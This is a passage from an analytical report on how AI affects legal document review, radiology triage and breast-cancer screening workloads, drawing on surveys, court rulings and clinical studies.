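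Staff of Relativity and Redgrave's data business wrote the 2024 study, and Redgrave ran both of the 2026 tests on Relativity's product. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the 2026 papers report their unfavourable numbers. But another vendor's tool, or a less practised prompt writer, might not do as well.

### What review costs

Prices point in the same direction. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) collected 47 responses between August and November 2026. Of the 23 respondents who gave per-document prices for both generative review and on-site review by lawyers, 18 put generative review in an entirely lower price band. Three gave bands that met at 50 cents, two gave answers that could not be ranked, and none priced generative review higher. In the 225,000-document case described earlier, human reviewers would have cost between about 62 cents and $1.04 a document.

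The survey is small, and its publisher, Robinson, has a commercial interest as marketing chief of a company that sells both kinds of review. The price per document also excludes the cost of the people who write the prompt, check samples and handle files the software can't read. Keeling and colleagues add that negotiating a new method with the other side could make it more expensive than the old one, at least for now.

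Clients are not yet sure they are saving money. In a 2025 survey of 657 in-house lawyers by their professional association, 52% of the American respondents were using generative AI, but legal departments were not yet seeing lower bills from outside law firms. In a survey reported by Above the Law, 56% of in-house lawyers did not see generative AI as a way to control litigation costs, and one reason people gave for avoiding it was that "speed will reduce revenue", the same billing problem that slowed predictive coding.

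### How many lawyers use it

Surveys since 2023 give figures from 35% to 91%.

| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Everlaw, review software company, 2025 | 299 legal professionals in electronic discovery | 37% actively use generative AI in their work, up from 12% two years earlier |
| DISCO, review software company, late summer 2025 | 112 people, half in-house and half in law firms | 35% have brought it into routine legal processes |
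| Norton Rose Fulbright, law firm, September 2025 | Over 400 US in-house litigation staff | 64% use customised generative AI |
| ComplexDiscovery and EDRM, trade publisher and industry body, April–May 2026 | 49 people | 69% say their organisation is deploying it, up from 39% in autumn 2024 |
| Secretariat and ACEDS, consultancy and specialists' association, July 2026 | Professionals across the legal industry | 91% used it in the past year |

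Legal Tech Monitor reports the Everlaw results. Basu (2026) reports the Norton Rose Fulbright results in *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*, and ComplexDiscovery reports its own in *From deployment to discipline*. The last row comes from Secretariat (2026).

These figures cannot be added together or averaged because the surveys measured different things. Everlaw counted people, while ComplexDiscovery counted organisations, including those where only one team used the tool. Secretariat's 91% includes anyone who used a chatbot for drafting or web searches, and Norton Rose Fulbright's question was not about document review. The samples also overlap to an unknown extent, because the same small community answers many of these surveys. ComplexDiscovery had 49 respondents, so chance could move its result by 13 points either way, and its rise from 64% in late 2025 to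 69% may be due to chance. The rise from 39% is more convincing. EDRM's *Generative AI Survey #1* had only 19 responses, all from members of its own working group on the subject, and its organisers call generalising from them "ill-advised".

Everlaw says generative AI reached in three years a level of use that took cloud-based review software a decade. That speed is plausible because the same survey series showed use tripling in two years. But a lawyer can try a chatbot in an afternoon, while switching to the cloud means moving a firm's data, so similar levels of use don't represent equal amounts of change. Everlaw's estimate of time saved needs more caution. It found that 42% of users saved one to five hours a week, but its figure of 260 hours a year assumes five hours saved in each of 52 weeks. It then applied that figure to all 757 employees of an average large firm.

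None of the surveys measures how much of the reading in lawsuits is now done with generative AI. Many firms use it first for work they don't have to defend in court, such as summarising documents, building timelines and searching what the other side has sent. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) predicted that this would continue for the year, and that many large clients would not let firms use a model to decide what to hand over until a court had ruled.

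### What courts have allowed

They did not have to wait long. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in the federal court for northern California, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to cut down the files of 19 employees. It then had aiR for Review make the final decision on the relevance of 204,444 documents, with people checking samples from each category. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs made three demands, and Judge Laurel Beeler refused them all in an order signed on June 30, 2026:

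- LinkedIn did not have to drop the search strings, because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of them was deficient.
- It did not have to run the model over all 19 employees' files, which came to several terabytes, because the cost would be disproportionate.
- It did not have to disclose error rates or the number of people checking, because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what they had received.

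In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), the former judge who approved predictive coding in 2012, describes what he calls the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. The decision is a limited endorsement, because the plaintiffs never objected to the model making those decisions and the order binds no other court. It matters in practice because the judge treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and applied the existing rules. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, consider that restraint significant because in 2012 lawyers had needed a judge's reassurance before using predictive coding.

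The Redgrave comparison makes the refusal to order disclosure harder to defend. Only the party holding the documents can measure what its review missed, but the other side must now point to a gap before it may see the figures. The conventional figure can also be badly wrong, as the team's 100% was. Other judges have asked for more. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, a court in the same district ordered a party on July 2 to produce a sample as part of the checks on its review.

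Prompts may also become evidence. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) reports a ruling on an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she read. A district judge held that the other side was entitled to the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record. The ruling concerns expert witnesses. In ordinary document review, lawyers still argue that prompts reveal their legal strategy and deserve protection.

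England has guidance but no equivalent ruling. In late 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor forbade AI review in *Gormsen v Meta*, and left the method to the solicitor responsible. It described AI as acceptable where it assists human review under rigorous checks, but did not go as far as letting a model decide. The rules on disclosure in the business courts define technology-assisted review but predate generative AI. Shahid reports in the Law Gazette that the working group reviewing those rules ran a survey until February 2026, with a fifth of its questions on such technology, and was considering a best-practice guide on AI. ILTA published its own six-page guide in September 2025, and firms were citing it in letters to their opponents. Whittaker, in *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, thinks the reasoning in *Schulte* may carry weight with English practitioners.

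### The people who read the documents

Forecasts that software would replace document reviewers predate these tools. In John Markoff's March 2011 New York Times article *Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software*, the founder of Autonomy, which sold such software, estimated that one lawyer could do work that had once taken 500, and expected the legal sector to employ fewer people.

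Dana Remus, a law professor, and the economist Frank Levy tested that kind of claim against law firms' billing records in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017). They estimated that lawyers' hours would fall by about 13% if firms adopted all the new legal technology at once, or by about 2.5% a year over five years at a realistic pace. Document review took up only about 4% of lawyers' time at large firms, largely because firms had already passed the work to software, contract reviewers and outside vendors. Their estimate therefore applies to lawyers with many other tasks and is of little use for predicting the effect on people hired only to review documents.

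US official statistics show no collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these figures, from separate editions of its occupational handbook:

| | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, jobs | 728,200 | 864,800 |
| Lawyers, median pay | $112,760 | $151,160 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants, jobs | 256,000 | 376,200 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants, median pay | $46,680 | $61,010 |

The number of lawyers grew by 19% and the number of paralegals by 47%. This growth is poor evidence that review work survived, because predictive coding spread slowly and paralegals do many things besides reading documents. The median paralegal earned 38% more than the median American employee in 2010 but only 23% more in 2024. Software may not be the cause, since low-paid workers' wages rose unusually fast after the pandemic, which would shrink the lead of many professions. For 2024 to 2034, the bureau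 projected almost no change in the number of paralegals and 4% growth for lawyers.

These numbers barely capture contract reviewers. Most are qualified lawyers whom staffing agencies hire for weeks or months at a time, and the government has no occupational category for them. If 10,000 full-time reviewers lost their work and left the profession, the count of lawyers would fall by just over 1%, which would look like an ordinary bad year. If a reviewer gets four months of projects instead of ten, the count may not change at all. The reviews themselves are better evidence. Large reviews have used dozens to hundreds of contract lawyers, according to *Beyond the Bar*, and the Redgrave test shows how AI affects the need for such a team.

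Hours in that test fell from about 1,231 to 218, including the time spent reading flagged documents. The volume of documents would have to rise more than fivefold for reviewers to keep the same amount of work. Some growth is likely, because 96% of the people in the DISCO survey expected their workload to rise or stay the same. But courts limit how much a party must search, and in *Schulte* the judge refused to enlarge the collection even though a machine would do the first reading. Cheaper review therefore won't necessarily increase demand the way cheaper cloth once did. Contract reviewers will probably lose a large share of their work where firms fully adopt the method.

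How far that has happened is unknown. Keeling himself told Vanderbilt Law School that the technology could greatly reduce the labour of review but was not yet a full substitute for humans. In early 2026 large London firms such as Hogan Lovells still had teams of paralegals doing the first reading, though a senior associate at Hogan Lovells told the Law Gazette he expected AI to take over that work within a few years. At Gibson & Co, a five-partner firm in the north-east of England, lawyers were already using AI tools in disputes worth less than £100,000 with fewer than 5,000 documents, which had usually been too small for predictive coding.

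## Urgent scans: AI that reorders the radiologist's queue

Software that reorders the radiologist's queue benefits patients whose scans move up, but radiologists still have to read every scan because each patient needs a result. Lawyers save work with ranking software because they can stop before the end of the list.

Many radiologists read scans in the order they arrive. A weekend shift may begin with 60 to 70 cases waiting, according to the radiologist Raza Mushtaq in Diagnostic Imaging's *How AI-Enabled Triage Helps Navigate Weekend Call Duties in Radiology* (2026). One of them may show a stroke or a brain bleed, and nobody knows until someone opens it. Delay is especially harmful in strokes caused by a clot in one of the brain's large arteries. Doctors can often remove the clot with thrombectomy, a minimally invasive procedure, but every 20 minutes of delay cuts the chance of full recovery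 by around 1%, according to NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025).

### What the software does

Triage software checks a scan within minutes of arrival, usually for a single condition. If it detects signs of that condition, it moves the scan up the radiologist's list or sends an alert to a specialist's phone. In the older stroke workflow, the specialist learned of a clot only after a radiologist had read the scan and reported it. With an alert, the specialist can look at the images while the ordinary reading is still going on. The official description of the first such product, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073* (2018), calls it a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool".

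A radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not, whereas some breast-screening software replaces a second reader. The specialist who receives an alert must also check the images on a clinical workstation before acting.

### A queue of thirty scans

Suppose 30 scans are waiting, each takes 10 minutes to read, and one shows a critical condition. If one radiologist reads them in the order they arrived, an average of 14.5 scans come before the critical one, so it waits an average of 145 minutes.

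Software with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90% of critical scans. If its specificity is also 90%, it leaves 90% of the others unflagged, so it wrongly flags an average of 2.9 of the 29 other scans. The radiologist reads the flagged scans first, in arrival order.

- If the software flags the critical scan, half of the 2.9 false alerts come before it, and it waits 14.5 minutes.
- If the software misses it, all 2.9 false alerts and half of the 26.1 unflagged scans come before it, and it waits 159.5 minutes.

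average wait = 0.9 × 14.5 + 0.1 × 159.5 = 29 minutes

| | Arrival order | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| Critical scan, average wait | 145 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Other 29 scans, average wait | 145 minutes | 149 minutes |
| Total reading time | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |

The critical patient waits 116 minutes less, and the other 29 patients each wait four minutes more, which also adds up to 116 minutes. The software produces 3.8 alerts on average, of which 2.9 are false. Critical scans are so rare that about three in four alerts are false, even though the software classifies 90% of scans correctly.

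A four-minute delay matters little for a routine scan, but one of the 29 scans may show a different emergency that the software can't detect. If the software doesn't flag it, that scan waits about 163 minutes, 18 more than before.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) simulated this side effect in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). They modelled one radiologist reading brain scans with software that flagged only large clots. Patients with a subdural bleed, which collects between the brain and the skull, waited longer. The extra wait was under about 15 minutes at the setting that saved the most time for clot patients, but reached about 50 minutes when the software flagged far more scans by mistake. Adding a second program for subdural bleeds gave both groups shorter waits, but patients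 with a third condition that neither program covered could then fall behind. A hospital that buys triage software for one emergency therefore has a reason to buy it for the others too.

### From first clearance to routine use

The FDA first permitted stroke triage software in February 2018. Its maker, Viz.AI, had tested the software's accuracy on 300 scans against two specialist radiologists. It had also compared the alerts with the ordinary way of reaching a specialist, and the alerts came sooner in over 95% of cases, by an average of 52 minutes, according to Imaging Technology News (2018).

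The decision also created a new class of device, which the FDA (2020) wrote into federal regulations two years later. Manufacturers of later devices can get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The rule, *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* (Code of Federal Regulations), also requires evidence of effective triage, such as faster review of the flagged images. Mastrianni and colleagues count more than 87 cleared triage devices. In April 2026 the agency refused a request to exempt such software from review before sale. It was concerned about uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring products already in use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026).

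Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying hospitals extra for using stroke detection software in its 2021 financial year, which started in October 2020. It is harder to establish how many US hospitals use triage software now. The vendor RapidAI says that more than 2,500 hospitals use its platform, according to Imaging Technology News' *AZ Med X-ray AI Applications Now Available on RapidAI’s Enterprise Platform* (2026). It is unclear how many of them are in the United States, and some may not use the platform for triage, since it carries over 50 tools.

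The record is much clearer for England. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, covers all 107 hospitals there that admit patients with acute stroke. Five used AI imaging software at the end of February 2020, and 82 did three years later. By the summer of 2024, the National Health Service (NHS) had extended it to all of them.

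Most English stroke hospitals were using stroke software within five years of its first US clearance, a much faster spread than that of technology-assisted review among litigators. Hospitals had stronger reasons to adopt. Stroke centres have to report how quickly they treat patients, and US hospitals could collect an extra payment, whereas law firms stood to lose billable hours and faced disputes with opponents.

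### Stroke: faster treatment, less certain recovery

The early randomised evidence comes from *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a trial at four hospitals in the Houston area. The researchers switched on Viz.AI's alerts at one hospital after another during 2021, in random order, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare. They could then compare hospitals that had the software with those still waiting for it, and each hospital before and after it got the software.

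The trial covered 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy. Doctors had been starting the procedure about 100 minutes after the patient arrived, and with the alerts they started 11 minutes sooner, with a plausible range of 4 to 18 minutes. The share of patients who were independent after 90 days did not change significantly. By NHS England's rule of thumb, saving 11 minutes adds only about half a percent to the chance of full recovery, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

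Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation. An 11-minute gain seems unlikely to have caused so large a drop. The patients treated after the switch had slightly fewer clots in the main artery to the brain and fewer serious bleeds, though either difference could be due to chance.

The 11-minute gain may not all be due to the AI. The phone app also let everyone involved see the images and message each other, and staff knew colleagues could see how quickly they responded. A messaging app without image analysis might have produced part of it.

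Nagaratnam and colleagues studied many more patients but did not randomise. They compared 26 English hospitals that introduced the same software in a coordinated way with the other 81. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of stroke patients who received a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% in the 26 hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% in the others. Thrombectomy was becoming more common everywhere as doctors accepted more kinds of patient, so the software can account for only part of the doubling. But 69% of the comparison hospitals had also adopted AI by the end, which would make the software's effect look smaller than it was.

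The study also compared individual patients within the 26 hospitals, where doctors used the software in only 54% of cases. Small hospitals transferred patients for thrombectomy after a median of 128 minutes with the software and 192 minutes without it. Some of that gap may reflect which patients' scans went through the software, because staff who had to send scans by hand may have done so mainly when they already suspected a clot. The difference remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

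Patients whose scans went through the software did slightly better. On leaving hospital, 47.1% had no more than slight disability, compared with 45.6% of the others, and the same share of each group died in hospital. Four of the study's contributors work for Brainomix, which makes the software, but an independent body did the analysis. The improvement was much smaller than earlier publicity had reported. NR Times' *NHS AI tool will help 50% of stroke patients recover* (2025) reported that in NHS pilots the share of patients recovering independence had tripled, from 16% to 48%.

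Other recent studies also found faster treatment. At a Swedish university hospital, the median time from scan to the start of thrombectomy fell from 47 to 35 minutes, according to *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for Viz.AI, reported faster treatment at a US centre in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*. Neither study was randomised, and hospitals were trying to speed up stroke care in other ways at the same time.

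Faster treatment does not always improve patients' recovery. Mann (2026), in *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers*, reports on 876 patients treated before and after a busy US stroke centre adopted several AI tools. Outcomes did not change significantly. Maria Sanmartin, who led the research, expects more benefit at hospitals with slower procedures or fewer specialists. The English data support this. The software was associated with more than double the odds of thrombectomy at smaller hospitals, compared with about 28% higher odds at specialist centres.

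### Lung clots: a saving only when the list is long

For a scan that goes to the radiologist's list, the time saved depends on how long the list is. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, tested this on 11,252 chest scans for suspected lung clots at a single US academic hospital. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report, for patients who did have a clot:

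| | Before the software | With the software | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (could be chance) |

A new scan of some kind arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. Outside working hours there was hardly any queue, so reordering it could save little time. The researchers' queueing model, which assumed three radiologists on duty, predicted savings of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times, close to what happened. In the same model, adding a fourth radiologist cut the working-hours saving almost to zero.

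This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found a significant saving of 12 minutes for lung clots, and others whose savings of 7 and 8 minutes could have been due to chance. The gain can be much larger for scans that nobody is in a hurry to read. For clots found on scans done for another reason, one hospital cut the median time to a report from more than five days to about two and a half hours, but another found no significant change.

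Thompson and colleagues discarded almost a third of the original scans because the records showed the report finished before the scan was complete. Staff entered the scan times by hand, so some of the remaining times are probably wrong too. These errors could create a false time saving only if they differed before and after the software arrived, and the researchers see little sign that they did.

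### Chest X-rays and the effect of drafting

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), a study from Singapore, reported a much larger gain, but it tested triage together with a tool that drafts reports. Eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital wrote reports on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later they reported on the same X-rays again, after software had sorted them by urgency and proposed findings, which the radiologists accepted or rejected to build a report.

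The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. Triage cannot have caused most of that fall, because reordering a queue barely changes the average wait, as the invented example showed. Normal X-rays, which the software put last, also came back about 90% sooner.

Faster drafting doesn't seem to explain all of it either. Each radiologist had about 130 X-rays, which would take less than four and a half hours at two minutes each, so the average of nearly 15 hours probably includes time spent on other things. The radiologists did the first round during routine work, but in the second they worked through a saved set.

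The effect of triage is clearer within the second round, where the median critical X-ray had a report 19 minutes into the session and the median normal one after 64 minutes. In the first round, urgency made no significant difference to reporting time. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so the 45-minute gap is uncertain, but its size and direction fit what reordering should produce. The study did not measure whether patients did better or whether the faster reports were as accurate.

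AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) describes a Spanish study of a regional hospital that introduced AI triage of emergency chest X-rays. The study compared the last five months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, with about 5,100 X-rays in each period. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% of X-rays to 4.2%, while the use of follow-up CT scans stayed at about 5.5%. The researchers did not report reading times or patients' recovery. Fewer referrals save specialists' time, but the study doesn't show whether the patients no longer referred needed a specialist, and other changes at the hospital could have caused the drop.

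### The complaint that alerts add work

Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, thinks detection and triage software can slow radiologists down. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), he says they have to track down everything it flags and work out which findings are false. In the invented queue, three in four alerts would be false.

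When the software only reorders the worklist, a false alert adds no reading, because the radiologist would have read the scan anyway. False alerts sent to a phone can add reading, because a stroke specialist who opens one is looking at a scan that nobody would have sent them under the old workflow.

The burden of false alerts also depends on how common the condition is among the scans the software checks. About 15% of the scans in the study by Thompson and colleagues showed a lung clot. At the sensitivity and specificity the manufacturer reported, both about 90%, only four in ten alerts would be false. Manufacturers can lower that share by setting the software to flag fewer scans, but then it misses more patients. In the simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, patients with large clots saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of clot-free scans, more than double the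 9% or so that current products flag.

Checking the software's findings takes time too. In the Singapore study, radiologists rejected at least one suggestion on 47% of the X-rays. They still finished much faster, because the tool wrote the report around the findings they kept. The radiologists whom AI slowed down in the experiment described earlier had no such help with writing. Langlotz makes a similar distinction, praising software that drafts reports. The net effect of triage alone on radiologists' time is unknown, so Thompson and colleagues assumed in their model that it was zero.

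### The order of work and its amount

Triage barely changes the number of scans or the time needed to read each one. A hospital therefore needs about as many radiologists as before, so triage can explain little of any change in their number. Drafting tools could explain more, because they cut the time spent on each scan.

When triage works well, it can create work for other people. If twice as many stroke patients receive a thrombectomy, surgical teams do twice as many procedures and ambulances make more transfers between hospitals. The number of procedures could still grow a lot in England, where only 3.9% of stroke patients had one in 2023–24, although up to 15% were probably eligible.

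A larger change is that radiologists are no longer always the first to know what a scan may show. In Houston the alert often reached the stroke team before the images were available in the hospital's viewing system. Most small English stroke hospitals have no brain-imaging specialist on site, but the treating doctor can use the software's analysis and share the images with a regional centre straight away. The team may already be preparing to move the patient when the radiologist's report arrives.

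## Breast cancer screening: AI in place of the second reader

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). AI can reduce their workload by taking over some of the second readings, whereas triage software leaves radiologists with as many scans to read as before. In Britain, fewer than 1% of screening images show signs of cancer, according to Xinhua.

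### Meetings, call-backs and interval cancers

In Norway, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, two or three radiologists meet to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in 2024 radiologists discussed 7.2% of scans at these meetings and called back 3.2% of the women screened, and that 0.63% of the women screened turned out to have cancer. About four in five of the women called back did not have cancer.

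Some cancers get past both readers, or grow quickly after the scan, and are found before the next screening is due. These interval cancers are the best available test of whether fewer people can safely read each scan, because women whose scans look normal aren't tested further. The number of cancers found at screening can't show whether it is safe, because a programme that finds more may be catching dangerous tumours earlier or finding tiny growths that would never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. Counting interval cancers takes two years or more, so most studies have published their detection rates long before anyone could tell whether women were safer.

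### Three designs

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women. Two radiologists reading every scan make 200,000 readings. Programmes can use AI to reduce that number in three ways:

| Design | Readings by people | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every scan | 200,000 | none |
| One radiologist and the AI read every scan | 100,000 | 50% |
| AI picks the riskiest 10% for a second radiologist | 110,000 | 45% |
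| AI clears the safest 60% alone, and two radiologists read the rest | 80,000 | 60% |

The last two savings depend on where the programme sets the threshold. If 30% of women get a second reader instead of 10%, the total is 130,000 readings, a cut of only 35%.

The 45% cut in readings leaves 90,000 women without a second reader. If the software works well, most of the cancers are among the other 10,000. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of one product on old scans, and the older version gave its top risk score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If the 100,000 women have 600 such cancers and the top score covers the riskiest tenth, two people read the scans for 523 of the cancers and one person reads the scans for the other 77. In France the second reading finds up to 9% of cancers, according to *Impact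 of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*. At that rate, a second reader would have found about seven of the 77. The true number may be higher, since cancers that software rates as low-risk are probably hard for people to see too. For the programme to find as many cancers as before, the AI has to help radiologists find at least that many extra cancers elsewhere.

### MASAI, the randomised trial

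The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings with AI support, which implies that about 12% of scans in that group went to two readers.

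The trial's latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), reports the interval cancers. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis, quoted in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
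| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom nobody called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. Cutting the reading nearly in half did not make screening noticeably less safe, but the lower rate could be due to chance, so the trial can't show that screening became safer.

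The extra cancers are harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some were presumably diagnosed earlier than they would have been at the next screening, and others might never have caused any trouble. The next round of screening should help distinguish the two, because it will find fewer cancers in the AI group if the extra ones were found early. Encouragingly, the AI group already had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

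MASAI tested a combination of changes, so it can't show how much each one contributed to the result. Removing the second reader should cause a few cancers to be missed, but the software's prompts probably helped the remaining reader find more than were lost.

### Copenhagen: a change of routine

On November 18, 2021, without waiting for a trial, the Capital Region of Denmark began sending scans that AI rated as probably normal to a single experienced radiologist, and gave radiologists AI support on the rest. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in the year or so before the change with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after it. About 70% of scans went to one reader, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, and the number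 of readings fell by 33.5%.

The other results also seemed to improve. The call-back rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and the share of screened women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. One in three women called back had cancer, up from fewer than one in four.

But the women in the second group had waited longer since their previous screening, a median of 993 days instead of 845. Cancers had 18% more time to develop, and the detection rate rose by 18%. The match may be a coincidence, but the longer wait could explain the whole rise, with no contribution from the AI. The lower call-back rate is more convincing because the longer wait doesn't explain it, although a single reader also tends to flag fewer suspicious scans than two. Lauritzen and colleagues followed the women for at least 180 days, which is too short to count interval cancers.

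### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use it

Germany's PRAIM study, the largest of these, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every scan, so AI did not reduce the number of readings, although people often cite the study for that saving. For each scan, radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged scans that the software classified as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to look again.

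For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The call-back rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. AI alerts alone led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

These rates are statistical estimates, and the raw rates are closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to get quickly through the scans tagged normal, then went back to their usual software for the difficult ones, so the AI group had fewer cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by comparing scans with the same AI tag and the same pair of readers, and a placebo test found no sign of remaining bias. The correction is careful, but the result depends on it, unlike MASAI's. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 were confined to the milk ducts, the type that raises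 the most concern about overdiagnosis. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

The commonly cited 56.7% cut in reading is a calculation of what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 of the 1,679 cancers among 154,891 such scans, so the loss from skipping them appears tiny. But the radiologists spent 16 seconds on a typical tagged scan, knowing the software had tagged it normal, and they may have missed other cancers. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, will show how many, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to count them after two to three years.

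### Other live studies

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested the simplest design, in which AI replaces one of the two readers. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers among 58,344 women, while two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The study compared the two methods on the same women, who all still had two human readers, so it couldn't test how replacing one reader with AI affects interval cancers.

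A Spanish study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 tested the most radical design, in which no radiologist reads the scans that AI clears as low-risk. Two radiologists read the rest. The study used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the call-back rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

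Hospitals also have to get the software working. A study in Aberdeen of 17,421 women screened in 2023 obtained AI results for 10,889 of them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a coding error in an old IT system kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the software, and another 1,260 examinations were of types the software does not read. A programme that had already let its second readers go would have had to find people to read the scans without AI results. Among the women it assessed, the AI helped to find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

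### Simulations on old scans

Many of the largest reported savings come from studies in which researchers run software over scans that people have already read and work out which human readings the screening programme could have skipped.

| Scans | What the software would have done | Estimated saving | Estimated effect on cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249,000, Southern Denmark | Replaced the second reader | 48.7% of readings | Sensitivity 1.5% lower |
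| The same scans | Decided the low-risk and high-risk scans alone | 49.7% of readings | Slightly more found |
| 115,973, five NHS screening services | Replaced the second reader | 32% of reading time | 17.7% more found |
| 30,724, Norway | Sent only high-risk scans to a radiologist for a second reading | About 70% of readings | 2.7% missed |
| 55,589, France | Chose which scans got a second reading | 77% of second readings | One missed |

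The Danish results come from RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* and the British ones from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's software. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss the Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues and the French one by Tourasse and colleagues.

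The French figure of 77%, which made news in June 2026, is a cut in second readings only, so it isn't directly comparable with MASAI's 44% cut in all readings. In France a second radiologist reads only the scans that the first one judged normal, which is nearly all of them. Every scan still has a first reader, so cutting 77% of second readings removes about 38% of all readings.

Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, attributes 183 extra call-backs to the AI, 12 of which led to a cancer diagnosis. One of those 12 cancers was in a scan that the AI had rated low-risk, so the call-backs more likely came from the human second readers. If so, about 42,600 second readings of low-risk scans led to one cancer diagnosis, and the other 13,000 second readings led to 11. That is a strong argument for dropping second readings of low-risk scans, though it rests on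 only 12 cancers.

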